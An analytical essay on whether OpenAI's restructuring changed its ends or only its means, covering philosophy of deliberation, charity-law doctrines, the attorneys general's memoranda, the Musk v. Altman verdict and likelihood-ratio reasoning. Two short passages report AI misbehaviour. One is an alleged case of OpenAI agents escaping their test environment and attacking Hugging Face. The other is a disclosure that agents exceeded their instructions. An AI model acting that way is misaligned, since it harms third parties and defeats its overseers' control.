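Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for instance, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. The defence of OpenAI depends on a similar view, that the end is fixed and everything else is open to revision. Three modern philosophers have argued that the relation between ends and means is more complicated.

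Aurel Kolnai objected in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that people do deliberate about ends. We want several things at once, and a means to one usually requires giving up some of another, so when we choose the means, we also decide how much each end matters to us. On this view, a laboratory that accepts commercial pressure to buy computers has decided something about its ends, even if nobody there noticed.

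David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1976), pointed out that Aristotle's phrase for what contributes to an end covers two relations. Something can help bring the end about, as hiring a hall does for a concert, or it can be part of achieving the end, as playing the notes is. An orchestra that changes halls has changed its means, but if it stops playing, it is no longer giving a concert. Wiggins added that many ends start out vague. Someone who wants an interesting holiday has to work out what would count as one before looking for a cheap flight.

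In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) and related work, Henry Richardson described how people can refine an end without abandoning it, by adding detail about who should do what, how, when and for whom. He called this specification. Roughly, the new version is faithful if whatever satisfies it would also satisfy the old one. The Charter can pass as a specification of the vague purpose of 2015, since AGI that is safe and benefits everyone would also be AI technology that benefits the public. The mission sentence in the 2024 tax return is stricter than the old one in one respect, since "humanity" became "all of humanity", but is otherwise less specific. A laboratory could satisfy it while violating the old one, for example by benefiting everyone through a business under heavy pressure to produce returns, so Richardson's test does not guarantee that the old end survives.

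Of the means that OpenAI discarded, nonprofit control is the strongest candidate for being constitutive, meaning part of the end itself. Not For Private Gain argues that nonprofit governance of AGI belonged to the original end, and quotes OpenAI's earlier assurance that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". This view makes sense if benefiting humanity includes giving people a say over AGI, as well as cheap services and medicines from it. OpenAI's chief executive seems to agree that people should have a say. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that democratic processes, rather than AI laboratories alone, should settle key decisions about AI.

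The nonprofit's board was never democratic. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, the directors were the corporation's only members, and only members could elect directors. A board of eight or eleven people who choose their own successors is a poor substitute for giving humanity a say. It seems more accurate to call nonprofit control a safeguard, meant to hold later leaders to the mission when they were tempted to abandon it. That doesn't make removing it easier to justify. A safeguard against commercial pressure is supposed to cost money when it works, so the fact that it had become expensive is a weak reason to remove it.

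### Would OpenAI have reason to restore what it dropped?

Suppose a city library that has always lent books for free starts charging a dollar a loan during a budget crisis, and then someone leaves it a fortune. If the librarians still want everyone to be able to read, they now have a reason to end the charge. They might keep it and still serve that purpose, perhaps because the money pays for a van that takes books to remote villages, but then they should be able to show what it pays for. If they see no reason even to discuss the charge, they have probably stopped caring about free reading.

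The same question applies to OpenAI: if the obstacle that justified a change is gone, or is imagined gone, does the stated end give OpenAI a reason to go back? If it does, and OpenAI goes back, that is good evidence of adaptation. If OpenAI keeps the change, its leaders should be able to name what now serves the old arrangement's purpose. But it is easy to make claims about imaginary circumstances, and some changes are so hard to reverse that a sincere organisation might be unable to undo them.

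OpenAI's best defence of publishing less is that it announced the change in advance and gave a reason unrelated to money. In its Charter, it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and that it would share more safety and policy research. Since the reason is danger, the test is whether OpenAI becomes more open when a danger passes or turns out to be imaginary. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, then released it about nine months later. Altman now calls the original worry "misplaced". In August 2025 OpenAI released two newer models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download.

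OpenAI has sometimes restored openness. The harder cases are older models and methods that could no longer give a malicious user anything new but might still help a competitor. A laboratory that was secretive only for safety would have reason to publish those, while one protecting its commercial position would not.

Freedom from the need for financial return is a different problem, because money really was the obstacle. According to the lawyers' letter, GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. Donations could not have kept up. Once OpenAI had investors, calling itself unconstrained by a need for returns was at best misleading, so one can defend the deletion as making the statement more accurate.

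It also isn't clear that OpenAI can afford that freedom again, since it is still raising money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, a tiny fraction of its wealth on paper. But the Foundation can't use that wealth to pay for computers unless somebody buys the shares.

If OpenAI's own revenue someday covered all its costs, it would no longer need outside money, but its directors would still have to consider shareholders' returns. Ordinary shares carry a claim on profits for as long as the company exists, so OpenAI couldn't end that obligation without buying the shareholders out. A loan ends once it is repaid, and under the old profit cap investors' claims would also have run out eventually. OpenAI therefore took on a permanent obligation to meet a need that may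 be temporary. The lawyers' answer is that many investors had declined to invest because OpenAI couldn't offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". That is plausible, though it is one side's account of private negotiations.

OpenAI maintains that nonprofit control does not need restoring. The nonprofit still chooses the Group's directors, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the conditions of the restructuring, requires the company's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's. But OpenAI gave up the rule that the mission comes first in every decision, even though it had managed to raise money under that rule. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract with investors, carried a warning on the front that the mission and the Charter "take precedence" over any obligation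 to make a profit, and that the company might never make one.

According to the lawyers' letter, investors objected to the form of the equity, which OpenAI could have simplified while keeping the mission first. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain wrote that the directors of a public benefit corporation would have no duty to put the mission first by default, but that OpenAI could write one into the certificate. The attorneys general later obtained such a provision for safety and security decisions, which suggests that a wider one was legally possible. The only reason the lawyers gave for letting directors balance the interests was "accountability to investors and other stakeholders". If capital became plentiful and OpenAI's end had not changed, it would have a strong reason to extend the mission's priority to lobbying, pricing and products. Whether investors would have accepted this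 wider priority in 2025 is unknown.

OpenAI could still restore part of what its old board provided. Before October 2025, it had directors whose overriding duty was to the mission. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director to serve only on its own board. According to the critics' campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), the other nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The appointment met the terms of the agreement with California about six weeks before the deadline. Adding more directors who serve only on the Foundation's board would take very little money and no extra computing power, so the cost of AI research can't explain why there are only two.

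### The stop-and-assist clause and "Our principles"

The Charter's stop-and-assist clause applies only if the project ahead of OpenAI is "value-aligned" as well as safety-conscious. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but suggested the clause would typically take effect once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years. OpenAI said it feared that late-stage development would become a race without time for safety precautions.

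The clause matters because it concerns the one situation in which AGI's benefiting humanity and OpenAI's own success clearly diverge. A laboratory can accept losing the race to a trustworthy rival only if it cares more about that benefit than about winning. Not For Private Gain says that "under certain circumstances, the mission might require" OpenAI not to compete. The clause is therefore a good candidate for a constitutive means. It also requires nothing of OpenAI until its conditions arise, so OpenAI can't say that it had become too expensive to keep.

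On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published "Our principles" under Altman's name. He kept the mission sentence and listed five principles to guide the company's work:

- Democratization means resisting the concentration of power, as well as giving everyone access to AI.
- Empowerment means building products that help people reach their own goals and giving them wide latitude, with caution where the risks are uncertain and fewer constraints as evidence accumulates.
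- Universal prosperity means making AI cheap and plentiful, which is how Altman explains "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small".
- Resilience means working with governments and other companies against new risks such as engineered pathogens and cyberattacks, partly with the Foundation's money.
- Adaptability means revising positions as OpenAI learns more, and being open about the revisions.

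Altman left out the stop-and-assist clause, the primary duty to humanity, the promise to minimise conflicts of interest, and the statement that OpenAI's mission would be fulfilled if it helped others succeed. The closest he came to stop-and-assist was saying that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the clause in that it could apply when no rival is ahead, but Altman named no trigger and didn't promise to stop competing with anyone.

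heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the shift as a move away from AGI and long-term risk towards power and prosperity. Altman didn't repeal the Charter, and OpenAI still had it on its website on 24 June 2026, including the clause about stepping aside for a safer project. Desmarais's report in *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026) that OpenAI "will no longer step aside" for such a project is therefore too strong.

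OpenAI's agreement with California also bears on whether the Charter stands. Not For Private Gain reads it as requiring the company to adopt the Charter, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the California text commits the company to "publish" the Charter, which the parties describe as the principles it "will use to execute the Mission". That could be read as requiring the company to follow the principles, or only to keep them published. Not For Private Gain concedes that the clause would be legally binding on the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

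On a public policy page that was online in late November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the five principles guide its work. OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles and hasn't said which takes precedence. The Charter is still published, but it is unclear how strongly OpenAI is committed to it. The commitment is weaker than in 2023, when OpenAI told investors that the Charter came before profit.

If OpenAI never acts on the clause, it could argue that nobody has met the conditions. Outsiders could not easily prove otherwise, because OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned. OpenAI could also argue that the clause suits a world with one front-runner. When several laboratories are close together, stopping to help one of them might leave the others racing as hard as before. The second defence seems to me the most serious, but it is a reason to write a better clause, perhaps one that several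 laboratories sign, rather than to stay silent about the current one.

Competition law is another possible excuse. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown and wanted an American antitrust waiver to let laboratories coordinate. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman backed him and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Within days four consumers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

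The lawsuit makes the legal risk more than hypothetical, but the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, was already more than a century old when OpenAI wrote the clause. The provision such a case depends on forbids agreements between companies, so it would be a greater obstacle to assisting a rival than to stopping alone. Altman's support for slowing down carries some weight, but matching a competitor's commitment leaves the two companies' relative positions much as they were, while stop-and-assist would require OpenAI to give up its position.

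### The word "safely"

Critics cite the removal of "safely" more than any other evidence. It is stronger evidence than they think in one way, but weaker in another, because OpenAI was already using the new sentence elsewhere. The mission sentence in the Charter has never contained the word. For several years OpenAI used a longer statement in its tax returns, and it added "safely" to that statement only in 2022. In the 2024 return it switched to the older, shorter sentence from the Charter. OpenAI can also fairly point out that safety remains in the Charter's principles and in "Our principles", and that since October 2025 the Group's directors have had to consider only the mission on safety and security, a more concrete requirement than any earlier tax return imposed.

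The case that OpenAI's ends changed is stronger because the rewrite of its mission statement removed more than one word. The tax returns had also referred to "safe AI technology" since 2016, so the rewrite removed every mention of safety from them. In 2023, OpenAI also told investors that its mission was to ensure that "safe" AGI is developed.

OpenAI's best reply is that the word "safely" was redundant, since AGI that wasn't safe wouldn't benefit all of humanity. I doubt this works. Somebody who cared only about the average outcome might call a system beneficial if it had a 95% chance of making everyone much richer and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but nobody would call it safe. "Safely" limits the risks a laboratory may take along the way, and in that sense it describes the end rather than a means to it.

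This is the easiest case under the restoration test, because OpenAI could simply put the word back. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was still using the sentence without it. Its leaders may think the word is redundant, or they may not want a standard that others could hold them to. Ebrahim worries about the second possibility, because a board is harder to hold accountable for safety when its mission doesn't mention it. He also infers that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety, but supporting that would take evidence about its decisions, which the deletion doesn't provide.

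### Counting OpenAI's words

One study has examined OpenAI's vocabulary over nearly ten years. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" count as one, and had a computer count each concept by year. They also used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the texts that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word. These are some of their counts for the website:

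| Concept | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Benefit humanity | 0 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) contained any form of the word "ethics". Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only 7 used the word in the text. It was more common in research publications. Of the 180 that the researchers reviewed, 31 used some form of it, though usually in passing. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, diverged considerably from its initial mission, and engaged in "ethics washing", which means using ethical language for the sake of reputation.

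The counts don't support the claim about divergence. The website count for ethics was zero in every year from 2015 to 2018, so OpenAI had no ethics vocabulary there to abandon. The table also gives raw totals, which grow when a company publishes more, even if its priorities stay the same. Some words also changed meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a system's rule for choosing actions. Part of the rise in "safety" in 2019 came from research software called Safety Gym.

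The researchers didn't draw out their more useful finding. OpenAI's website used the language of safety more in 2024 than in any other year they counted, but OpenAI removed that language from its tax return for the same year. Someone could conclude that safety mattered more than ever or had stopped mattering, depending on which document they read. Neither is good evidence of whether OpenAI's ends changed, because each could read much the same either way. Laboratories write about safety often when they care about it, but also when their customers and regulators are nervous.

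In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the testing environment. OpenAI has not yet had the chance to defend itself in court. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's conduct did not match its words, and counting its uses of the word "safety" would not have revealed the gap.

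A statement is better evidence when somebody can enforce it. OpenAI told investors in a 2023 notice that they might never see a profit, and it could later have used that notice against anyone who complained. A sentence on a website gives nobody such a right, but the attorney general can go to court to enforce the purpose clause in a charity's certificate of incorporation.

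## How charity law separates a change of purpose from a change of method

Judges have long had to decide whether a charity that does something new has changed its purpose or only its methods. The doctrine of equitable deviation lets a court relax a founder's rules about how to run a charity. The doctrine of cy pres, from the old French for "as near as possible", lets a court replace the purpose itself, though courts are much more reluctant to do this.

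Both doctrines developed in the law of charitable trusts. In a charitable trust, a person called the settlor hands property to trustees, who must use it for a public purpose. The standard American summary of the rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* (2003), by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it, though it doesn't bind them.

### Deviation and cy pres

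Under Section 66 of the Restatement, which covers deviation, a court may change the terms on which trustees manage or distribute the property if, because of circumstances the settlor didn't anticipate, the change will further the trust's purposes. The Institute's stricter 1959 version required trustees to show that keeping to the terms was impossible or illegal, or that unforeseen circumstances meant it would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purpose. An article on the legal site JD Supra gives the example of a trust that may invest only in insured bank accounts and government securities. If the restriction is undermining the charity's work, a court can lift it without changing what the money is for.

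Section 67 covers cy pres. A court may redirect the property only if the original purpose meets one of four conditions:

- It is unlawful, as with a scholarship that excludes applicants by race.
- It is impossible, perhaps because the school that was to receive the money has closed.
- It is impracticable, for example because the fund is far too small to build the hospital it was meant for.
- It is wasteful to spend all the property on it, in which case the court may redirect only the excess.

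The new purpose must reasonably approximate the old one. Vermont's *Cy pres* statute has the same four grounds and adds that the property doesn't go back to the settlor. *Beyond Donor Intent* explains that whoever wants the change, usually the trustee or the attorney general, bears the burden of proof.

Managers' belief that they have found a better use for the money is not a ground for changing a charity's purpose. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million to charity in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. The shares were soon worth hundreds of millions, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. A court refused in 1986, although the money would probably have done more good in those counties. The New York Community Trust (2013) also describes waste as a narrow ground that applies only when a gift has grown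 dramatically, and only to the part that the original purpose can't reasonably absorb.

The boundary between the two doctrines isn't always clear. Albert Barnes, an art collector, directed that his paintings stay exactly where he had hung them in a Philadelphia suburb. In 2004 a judge treated their location as a matter of administration and let the Barnes Foundation, which was short of money, move them into the city. Opponents thought seeing the art in that setting was part of what Barnes wanted to give people. In effect, they were arguing that the location was a constitutive means, and a judge who agreed would have had to apply the harder test.

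### How far the rules reach a corporation

OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation, not a trust. It owns its property outright, and its directors run it under a certificate of incorporation that they can usually amend. They therefore seldom need a court's permission to change methods, and the legal limits apply mostly to the purpose. The directors can borrow, sell assets or set up a subsidiary on their own judgement, as long as they act loyally and with care.

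California courts treat a charitable corporation's property as held in trust for the purposes in its articles, even if donors attached no conditions. Amending the articles doesn't necessarily free property the charity already holds from the earlier purposes. In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), the highest court of Massachusetts held that gifts made before a charity amended its purposes must still serve the earlier ones. OpenAI put its current mission sentence into its certificate in 2020. Under that reasoning, anything it received before then would still have to serve the 2015 wording, which refers to open source and private gain. It is hard to say how much this covers today, because OpenAI spent the early donations years ago and the research they paid for is now part of the business.

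OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have been more willing to apply ordinary corporate law to charities. But the California Attorney General also supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, and the October 2025 memorandum names OpenAI's nonprofit as one of them.

### A hospital and a medical school

The closest Californian precedent concerns a hospital in Los Angeles. Quimbee's case summary, *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, describes a charity with ties to the Catholic Church, formed in 1927 primarily to operate a hospital. Its articles also allowed other medical charity. When the hospital got into financial difficulty, the charity leased it to an outside operator for millions of dollars and planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people.

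The charity argued, correctly, that its articles allowed it to run clinics. The attorney general, Evelle Younger, replied that it had held itself out as a hospital and couldn't stop being one. In 1977 the Court of Appeal agreed with Younger. The judges accepted that the charity could run clinics as well as a hospital but ruled, without asking whether the clinics would do more good, that it could not give up the hospital for them.

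Thirteen years earlier, California's Supreme Court had considered a subtler change. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons trained doctors in osteopathy, a branch of medicine that emphasized manipulating the bones and muscles. According to the allegations in a separate suit, *Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons v. California Medical Ass'n*, the college had taught since 1914 and had property worth more than $5 million. When the state's osteopaths merged with the conventional medical profession in the early 1960s, most of the trustees turned the college into an ordinary medical school, and the trustees they had outvoted sued.

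In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), Chief Justice Roger Traynor revived a suit that the trial court had dismissed. He held that if the college held its assets to teach osteopathy, as the plaintiffs alleged, using them to teach conventional medicine could be a breach of trust, even though the school would still be training doctors. He also held that a minority of trustees could bring such a suit, because an attorney general can't know what is happening inside every charity. The decision concerned only whether the case could go ahead, so it is weaker authority on charitable purpose than *Queen of Angels*. The college remained a conventional medical school and later became part of the University of California, Irvine.

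### From a hospital to a laboratory

OpenAI's December 2024 plan looks a lot like the hospital lease, since the nonprofit would have traded control of the laboratory for wealth to spend on other charitable work. Under the reasoning in *Queen of Angels*, the size and usefulness of the grants wouldn't have mattered.

The October 2025 outcome is a weaker match, because the Foundation appoints the company's directors. It is closer to a charity that moved its hospital into a company, let in outside shareholders and kept the right to choose the board. *Queen of Angels* doesn't forbid that, but it does undercut one defence of the result. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the Foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world. The hospital charity had made much the same kind of argument about its clinics. Pointing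 to a charity's wealth is a good response to the charge that someone took its money, but a wealthy charity may still have stopped doing its job.

The analogy fails mainly because OpenAI never described its purpose as concretely as the hospital did. Anyone can see whether a hospital charity still runs a hospital. The 2015 certificate describes funding the research, development and distribution of AI, which a charity could do without running a laboratory, and the present mission states only an outcome. A judge who read these words literally might have allowed even the December 2024 plan. A vague purpose clause gives a board more legal freedom and makes a breach harder to prove, but it doesn't make drift less likely.

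*Holt* is more useful on openness. Someone could argue that closed, commercial AI research differs from open, noncommercial research as conventional medicine differed from osteopathy, so OpenAI could stay in the same field and still change its purpose. This argument's weakness is that osteopathy was the college's stated subject, while OpenAI promised open source only "when applicable".

OpenAI's claim that donations could never pay for its computing is strong, and a court might well have accepted that a purely donor-funded laboratory had become impracticable. But a charity that relies on cy pres has to prove its case to a judge, and a charity that relies on deviation has to show that the new terms serve the old purpose. OpenAI asked no court for either ruling before it restructured. It negotiated with two attorneys general instead, as corporate law allowed.

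The conditions for deviation still make a good informal test of OpenAI's changes, but the result depends on which year is the baseline. In 2015 the founders probably didn't foresee that they would need billions of dollars, so taking on investors looks like a response to new circumstances. By 2017 they were already quarrelling about how to raise such sums, according to trial evidence in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it expected to need substantial resources and that its primary duty was to humanity, so it can hardly claim that an unforeseen need for capital justified weakening that duty. But it may not have foreseen how much it would need, and a court applying section 66 might accept that as enough.

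### What the attorneys general required

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis & Company. As Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains, she legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". She wanted the safety mission to rank above the company's financial interests, the nonprofit to stay in control, and the nonprofit to get a fair deal in both money and access to technology. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated alongside her. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the memoranda that resulted. These are the main ones, with the limits that matter most:

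| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | The Group's directors may consider only the mission | They may weigh other interests in all other decisions |
| Safety and Security Committee | It stays under the Foundation, has a contractual right of approval over the Group's safety-related actions, and can halt a release | OpenAI may change its powers after notifying California |
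| Committee chair | The chair stays off the Group's board but may attend all its meetings and see the information its directors get | The chair has no vote there |
| Board appointments | Only the Foundation appoints the Group's directors, and most must be independent | The right lasts only while the Foundation keeps its special shares, which its own board may give up |
| Major changes | The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create most new kinds of voting share | Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board |
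| Notice | California gets 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker appointment rights or a move out of the state | The memorandum contains no veto for the attorney general |
| Help for the Foundation | The Group provides research, models and staff without charge | The help must be reasonable, though the Foundation's board decides any dispute |
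| Reporting | The Group reports publicly on its mission at least once a year, and senior staff meet California officials quarterly | The Group writes the report |

The rule on safety decisions is the strongest of these because it bars the directors from considering profit at all. But the California memorandum doesn't define a safety issue. If a rival is about to launch a product and OpenAI's testers want another month, the directors could treat the release date as a safety decision or as a commercial decision with a safety aspect. The committee's right of approval provides some protection against the directors choosing whichever label is convenient.

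The California text commits the company to publish the Charter, while Jennings announced that the company's mission will include "using the principles" in it. If that accurately summarizes what OpenAI agreed to in Delaware, the stop-and-assist clause has firmer legal support than the California wording suggests.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Weissman overlooks that the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though Altman's quick return supports his doubt about whether that control works in practice.

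### Why "no objection" is not a ruling

Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and the California memorandum provides that Bonta "shall not object". Neither found that OpenAI had kept to its purpose. An attorney general who doesn't object has decided, on the current facts and terms, not to go to court.

In the California memorandum, Bonta relied "expressly and solely" on information and assurances from OpenAI, including that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. His promise not to object would lapse if OpenAI had left out anything material, or if its business changed enough to make the information out of date. The parties agreed that the memorandum wouldn't determine anyone's rights in other litigation, and Bonta reserved all of his. No judge heard witnesses or gave reasons. The memorandum covers only the recapitalization, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI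 acted properly when it created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019 or expanded its deal with Microsoft in 2023.

Attorneys general can also settle for reasons unrelated to a charity's purpose. Litigation is slow and uncertain, and OpenAI matters to California's economy. The memorandum begins with several clauses about jobs and tax revenue, and the first thing OpenAI agreed to was keeping its headquarters in the state.

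The decision is still modest evidence in OpenAI's favour. Two offices with better access to its records than any outside critic reviewed the plan for about a year. They had objected to the earlier version, so their approval wasn't automatic. They probably thought the final structure was legally defensible, or at least that a negotiated improvement was better than a lawsuit. Their agreement didn't give OpenAI general immunity, as California showed when it sued over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026.

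### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk sued in federal court on 5 August 2024. In January 2026, as Law360 reported, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case for OpenAI without a trial, leaving alive his allegation that false promises had duped him into donating $38 million. The fraud claims were no longer in the case when it reached the jury. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, sets out the three claims that were:

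- Breach of charitable trust, against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation, for failing to use donated assets as they had to.
- Unjust enrichment, against the same three and OpenAI Group, for profiting at the charity's expense.
- Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, against Microsoft.

Musk wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

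Musk and OpenAI disputed whether he could sue at all. Traditionally, the attorney general enforces a charity's purposes, and donors can't. OpenAI (2025) argued in a pretrial motion that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. Musk replied that California law lets a person sue when a charity solicits a gift from them and then misuses it, and the two sides were still filing arguments about this during the trial, as MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reports.

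Musk also had to show that his gifts had created a trust. The judge told the jury that a gift for a specific purpose can create one, but a gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't. Her example, reported in Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026), was a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease, rather than to the hospital generally. Musk said he had given money for safe, open-source AI that would enrich nobody. OpenAI said he had simply supported the organisation.

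So the jury had a narrower question to decide than whether OpenAI had drifted from its purpose. In *Queen of Angels*, the charity's own articles and history determined the purpose of everything it owned, and no donor had to prove anything about a particular gift. Even if the jurors had decided that Musk's $38 million came without conditions, OpenAI could still have drifted from its stated purpose. Gonzalez Rogers also excluded most evidence about AI safety and told the lawyers that the trial was not about whether AI harms humanity.

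The jurors never got that far, because they first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. The limit was three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, so his suit was too late if he knew, or should have known, that he had the first claim before 5 August 2021 or the second before 5 August 2022. Musk said that OpenAI's 2019 and 2021 deals with Microsoft hadn't troubled him and that the breach came with the $10 billion deal of 2023. The defence pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that OpenAI had set up the for-profit in 2019. Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly cited a September 2020 tweet in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI.

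On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims had been filed too late. According to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), they answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form and, under its instructions, skipped the rest, including whether anyone had breached a trust. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise. She accepted its finding the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and dismissed all three claims, including the one against Microsoft.

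Nobody has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, though both sides have talked as if someone had. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, said in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". The verdict supports that only for Musk's account of when he learned of the alleged breach. Musk wrote that the one open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, but a court can find that a claim came too late without deciding whether it was valid.

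Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when change is gradual. A donor who sues at the first small departure will probably lose, because little has happened yet. But if the donor waits until the pattern is obvious, they may be told that the first departure was sufficient warning and the suit is too late. OpenAI's lawyers faced a similar difficulty, because they had to argue that events before 2021 should have alerted Musk to a wrong that they said never occurred.

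Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360 and The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report of 26 November, still gives the May verdict as the outcome and mentions no appellate decision. It also says that another trial between Musk's companies and OpenAI is set for March 2027, but that case is about competition in the chatbot market, not OpenAI's charitable purpose.

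If the appeal succeeded on timing alone, another court would still have to decide whether there was a trust and whether OpenAI had breached it. California's attorney general could raise those questions without Musk. State law gives that office ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so a challenge to the 2023 Microsoft deal could probably come as late as 2033.

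## Why giving up revenue or speed is evidence of purpose

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI kept to its purpose, so outsiders have to infer its aims from its conduct. As with the microfinance lenders, decisions in which revenue and mission conflict are the most informative, because a laboratory devoted to its mission and one devoted to profit would both raise money, buy computing power and release products.

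A mission-led laboratory is more likely than a profit-led one to give up revenue or speed when the mission calls for it, so a laboratory that does this gives some evidence that its mission leads. The evidence is stronger the less likely a profit-led laboratory was to do the same thing.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, *L*:

*L* = (probability of the act if the mission leads) ÷ (probability of the act if profit leads)

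The odds that the mission leads, after the act, are the odds before it multiplied by *L*. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how CIA analysts tried this rule on warnings of war. If a country is twice as likely to send troops to a border when it is about to attack as when it isn't, the ratio is 2, and news of the troops doubles the odds of an attack. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, however dramatic it looks.

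The examples below use invented probabilities. Each starts from a 50% chance that "the mission leads", meaning that the laboratory would usually favour the mission when it conflicts with profit. "Profit leads" means that it would usually favour profit.

| Act | Probability if the mission leads | Probability if profit leads | *L* | Chance that the mission leads, after the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
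| Revenue grows | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 49% |
| The laboratory pauses a release | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% |
| It pauses a release after a public scandal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |

Revenue growth is almost no evidence of a laboratory's purpose, because nearly every laboratory wants it. An unprompted pause is much stronger evidence. A pause after a scandal is weaker evidence, because customers, regulators and staff are all pressing for one, which gives even a profit-led laboratory reasons to stop. OpenAI's training pause of September 2026 is closer to a pause after a scandal, since it followed the company's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

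A scandal might also make a mission-led laboratory more likely to pause. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.75, the ratio would still be 1.2 and the conclusion would be the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states the general rule that the absolute size of the probabilities is irrelevant to the strength of the evidence.

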